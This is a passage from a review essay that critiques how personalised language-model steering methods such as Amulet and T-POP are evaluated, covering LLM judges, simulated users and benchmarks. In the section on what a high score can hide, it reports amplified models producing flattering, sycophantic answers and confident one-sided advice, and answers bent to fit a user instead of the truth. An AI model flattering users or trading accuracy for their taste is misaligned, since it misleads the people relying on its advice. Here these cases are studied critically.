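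Agreement is much worse when the users themselves judge the outputs. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, interviewed 21 computer scientists as they used a system that writes literature reports tailored to each researcher. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of its outputs. For each output that a researcher disliked, Balepur and colleagues added two that the same person had liked, then asked four language models to predict whether the researcher had liked each one. The models had the same material as the researchers, along with examples and definitions. None of them did significantly better than always guessing "liked", which would have been right two thirds of the time.

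The interviews also revealed nine common faults that the system's automatic tests had missed, such as overstating a researcher's expertise or narrowing a search too much. This was harder than recognising a concise answer, and Balepur and colleagues accept that another prompt or a specially trained judge might do better. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a study with 47 podcast listeners, in which judges given a profile of each listener identified 66% of the episodes that clearly didn't suit that person.

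Averages can hide this kind of failure. If half the users love an answer and half hate it, a judge that always rates it mediocre matches the average rating but no individual user's. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) also makes the general point that matching average ratings doesn't guarantee a faithful simulation of any individual. Some researchers check their judge without using people at all. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) validated its GPT-4o judge by having language models vote on whether the judge had followed its instructions.

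### Simulated users

A language model can also stand in for the user during the experiment by asking questions or choosing between answers. Researchers can then test a method like T-POP over a hundred choices without tiring a human participant.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people. Both had to get an AI customer-service agent to complete tasks such as booking a flight. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings, different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator scored 76.0 and GPT-4o scored 71.2. Simulated users were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and rarely complained about mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

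T-POP's simulated user never holds a conversation, so judging answers accurately matters more than conversing realistically. GPT-4o's ratings of the agent differed from people's by about a quarter of the scale on average, and simulated ratings were generally too positive. This positive bias may do less harm when the task is to choose between two answers, because overrating both cancels out.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) supports the more optimistic view. It used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. Ratings from its best simulators, which had profiles of the users' backgrounds and message styles, had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings on both tasks. This is compatible with what Zhou and colleagues found, because a simulator can rank assistants in roughly the right order while rating all of them too highly.

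Simulators also represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Testing with simulated users also underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

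Balepur and colleagues found that simulations can overstate the benefit of personalisation. With simulated researchers, a judge model preferred suggestions tailored to the researcher over generic ones in 91% to 95% of cases. In a pilot study, however, five real researchers liked the two kinds about equally.

### The same model as user and judge

T-POP's evaluation uses GPT-4o as both the simulated user and the judge. GPT-4o first makes the choices from which T-POP learns, guided by a one-sentence preference such as a request for concision. It then judges the final answers using the same sentence and instructions. A high win rate shows that T-POP learned GPT-4o's idea of concision from those choices, without seeing the sentence. This tests whether T-POP can learn from choices, but T-POP could also do well by learning GPT-4o's quirks.

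Qu and colleagues recognised this risk, so they also used ArmoRM and the two other judges. T-POP's win rate stayed above 90% with all of them, so its success with concise answers doesn't depend on GPT-4o judging its own choices. The evaluation is still partly circular because the sentence that fully defines the simulated user's preferences is also the criterion the judges apply. The judges therefore can't detect whether T-POP has learned the wrong thing about a person.

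One-word styles also simplify the test. A real user who likes short answers may want a long one about a mortgage, or may dislike the clipped tone that often comes with brevity. Qu and colleagues made the test somewhat more realistic by combining preferences that can conflict. T-POP scored 0.546 and Amulet 0.535 for "academic and accessible" answers, 0.520 and 0.518 for "structured and empathetic", and 0.612 and 0.616 for "creative and concise". These differences are too small to favour either method, and the combinations are still short labels that apply equally to every question.

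Researchers can also measure success with records of real choices. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) builds a benchmark from choices that people made for themselves in two public datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Software learns from some of a person's choices and has to predict the others. Language models still influence the result, because GPT-4o-mini selected the questions that seemed suitable for personalisation, and the benchmark keeps only pairs on which five judge models disagreed strongly. After filtering, only 131 of Chatbot Arena's 13,383 users remained. A test like this can show that software has learned something about a person's taste, but not that the person would like new answers it steers, because the choices are between answers that already exist.

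### Benchmarks with stated preferences

PrefEval, the benchmark on which *REAR* got its clearest gains, tests whether an answer respects a preference that the user revealed earlier in the conversation, which is narrower than whether the user is satisfied. According to *REAR*, a judge model checks each written answer separately for helpfulness, violations of the preference, consistency and invented content, and combines the results. For the multiple-choice part, a program instead compares the model's choice with an answer key.

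People can agree more easily on whether an answer violates a stated preference than on whether it is creative. If the user dislikes games and the answer recommends a quiz game, the answer has failed. PrefEval also checks for helpfulness and invented content, so an answer shouldn't pass just by appearing to follow the preference. This may partly explain why Amulet did so much worse on PrefEval than on its own tests.

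A benchmark that always pairs a question with a relevant preference can't detect when a model applies a preference where it doesn't belong. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* gives the example of a user who likes a lively home full of guests and asks what to buy for a moody cat. The model works that preference into its advice. The paper attributes this to a tendency to reuse and extend whatever is in the context. Amplifying the effect of the preference text could plausibly make this problem worse.

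### Asking people

The papers on Amulet and T-POP report no ratings from people, which is common. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Eighteen used synthetic users and 17 used language models as judges, but only two ran studies with real end users.

Whether people rate answers for themselves or for someone else also matters. Participants in the Context Steering study rated answers for imaginary film fans, so they were applying a description, much like a judge model. PReF's 28 volunteers chose answers for themselves, which is closer to observing the latent reward than anything else in this literature.

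Even a user's own rating is only a proxy for the reward. In PRISM, people sometimes rated identical answers very differently. Balepur and colleagues add that participants' choices reflect what they think a system can do as well as what they want. One participant avoided complex requests until the system had handled simple ones well. People also have to guess how useful an answer will be before they have used it. Balepur and colleagues suggest following users for longer and recording behavior such as how much time they take and which citations they open.

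Cost only partly justifies leaving people out of evaluations. Participants in the 21 interviews earned $30 to $40 an hour for 90 minutes each, or about $1,100 in total. The researchers' time probably cost more, but a blind comparison between Amulet and plain prompting, with users who wrote their own preferences, would be a small project.

### What a high score can hide

Two of the proxies used for Amulet and T-POP ignore truth almost completely. Both methods were tested on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues used only the questions and scored the answers for how well they fit a preference such as "creative". Qu and colleagues did the same, although they describe the dataset as a way to assess factuality. They instructed GPT-4o to focus on the attribute and "not general quality". A short false answer can therefore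 score higher than a longer true one.

The results for sycophantic answers show where this leads. Amulet had the highest score in 15 of 16 settings, or 93.8%, as high a rate as for creative answers. These are the average scores over the four question sets:

| Model | Ordinary answers | Preference prompt | Linear Alignment | Amulet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
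| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Llama-3.1-8B's score on the personal-preference questions rose from 0.34 to 0.69, which Zhang and colleagues report as a gain of 102%. This counts as a success in the evaluation because the request was for flattery. But asking for flattery barely changed the scores of three of the four models, whereas amplifying the request changed them a great deal. If training had made those models less likely to flatter, amplification overcame that effect.

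The sample answers that Zhang and colleagues print, all from Llama-3.1-8B, show what kind of text gets high scores. The unsteered answer to a question about the best mobile phone brand is that the choice depends on budget and needs, and it lists several brands. Amulet's sycophantic answer opens with "Friend extraordinary individual such as yourself" and calls one Samsung series the "paragon of mobile phone excellence". The preference was about tone, but the advice also changed from a balanced list to a single confident recommendation. The steered answer to a question about looking after a car battery praises the user's diligence and heads its first tip "Regular Maintenance, Your Way of Showing Love".

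When the preference was for a verbose answer about travel scams, Amulet produced ornate vocabulary rather than more information. It addressed "peripatetic individuals" and reached the length limit without giving any practical advice. By that point, the unsteered answer had given two tips and begun a third.

The concise answers contain factual errors. One question asks what happens if you give a man enough rope, an idiom about letting people cause their own downfall. Linear Alignment's answer explains this correctly, but Amulet's shorter one warns of "a serious and potentially life-threatening situation", as if the rope were real. Another question asks which language has the most speakers without being an official language of the United States. Amulet answered Mandarin. The country had no official language at federal level until March 2025, so the literal answer at the time was English. The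 unsteered model, the preference prompt and Linear Alignment also got this wrong, so amplification doesn't cause every error, and a few chosen examples can't establish how often it does.

### Costs to accuracy and safety

There are few direct measurements, and the best one for amplified decoding is still Context Steering's small loss of accuracy on science questions. Zhang and colleagues report no truthfulness or safety scores for Amulet, but they warn that people could use it to obtain harmful text.

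Research on other kinds of personalisation gives reason for concern. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) finds that personalised models sometimes answer factual questions to fit the user's history instead of the truth. Its remedy, also applied at test time, improved factual accuracy across several models while keeping the personalisation. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) fine-tuned reward models to individual preferences and then tested them on reasoning and safety. On two of three datasets, the models became better at predicting preferences but substantially worse at judging reasoning and safety, a loss the paper calls the "personalization tax". Little changed on the third. Because the experiment changed the reward models' weights, it is not direct evidence about Amulet, but it does apply to best-of-N and any other method that relies on a reward model fitted to one person.

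Amplification can also improve accuracy if the user's preference is for accuracy. *REAR* tested a model that answers questions about images, using a preference text about staying faithful to the facts and admitting uncertainty. Choosing among 16 answers with this text lowered the rate of invented content from 28.1% to 21.9%. When the model itself judged the 16 answers, the rate was 24.0%, so most of the improvement came from having several answers to choose from. The effect on truth seems to depend largely on what the user asks for, with a higher risk of false answers for a user who wants flattery or an uplifting answer about a medical result than for one who wants care.

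### Which models researchers have tested

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and most of it from models with seven or eight billion. Many of these models date from 2023 or 2024. Amulet's tests ran from Qwen2-0.5B to Llama-2-70B, and T-POP's from Qwen2-0.5B to Llama-3.1-8B. *REAR* includes some newer Qwen3 models, but its models have only four to eight billion parameters.

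None of these three papers tests a model that reasons at length before answering or an agent that uses tools, so the results may not carry over to them. Such tests are hard to find elsewhere. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before its answer, and amplifying "Be concise" throughout could shorten the reasoning as well as the reply. In an agent, the next token may be part of a command or a file name, and a small push toward the user's favourite style could make the command fail. Software could steer only the final message to the user, but then it would not influence the decisions that led to that message.
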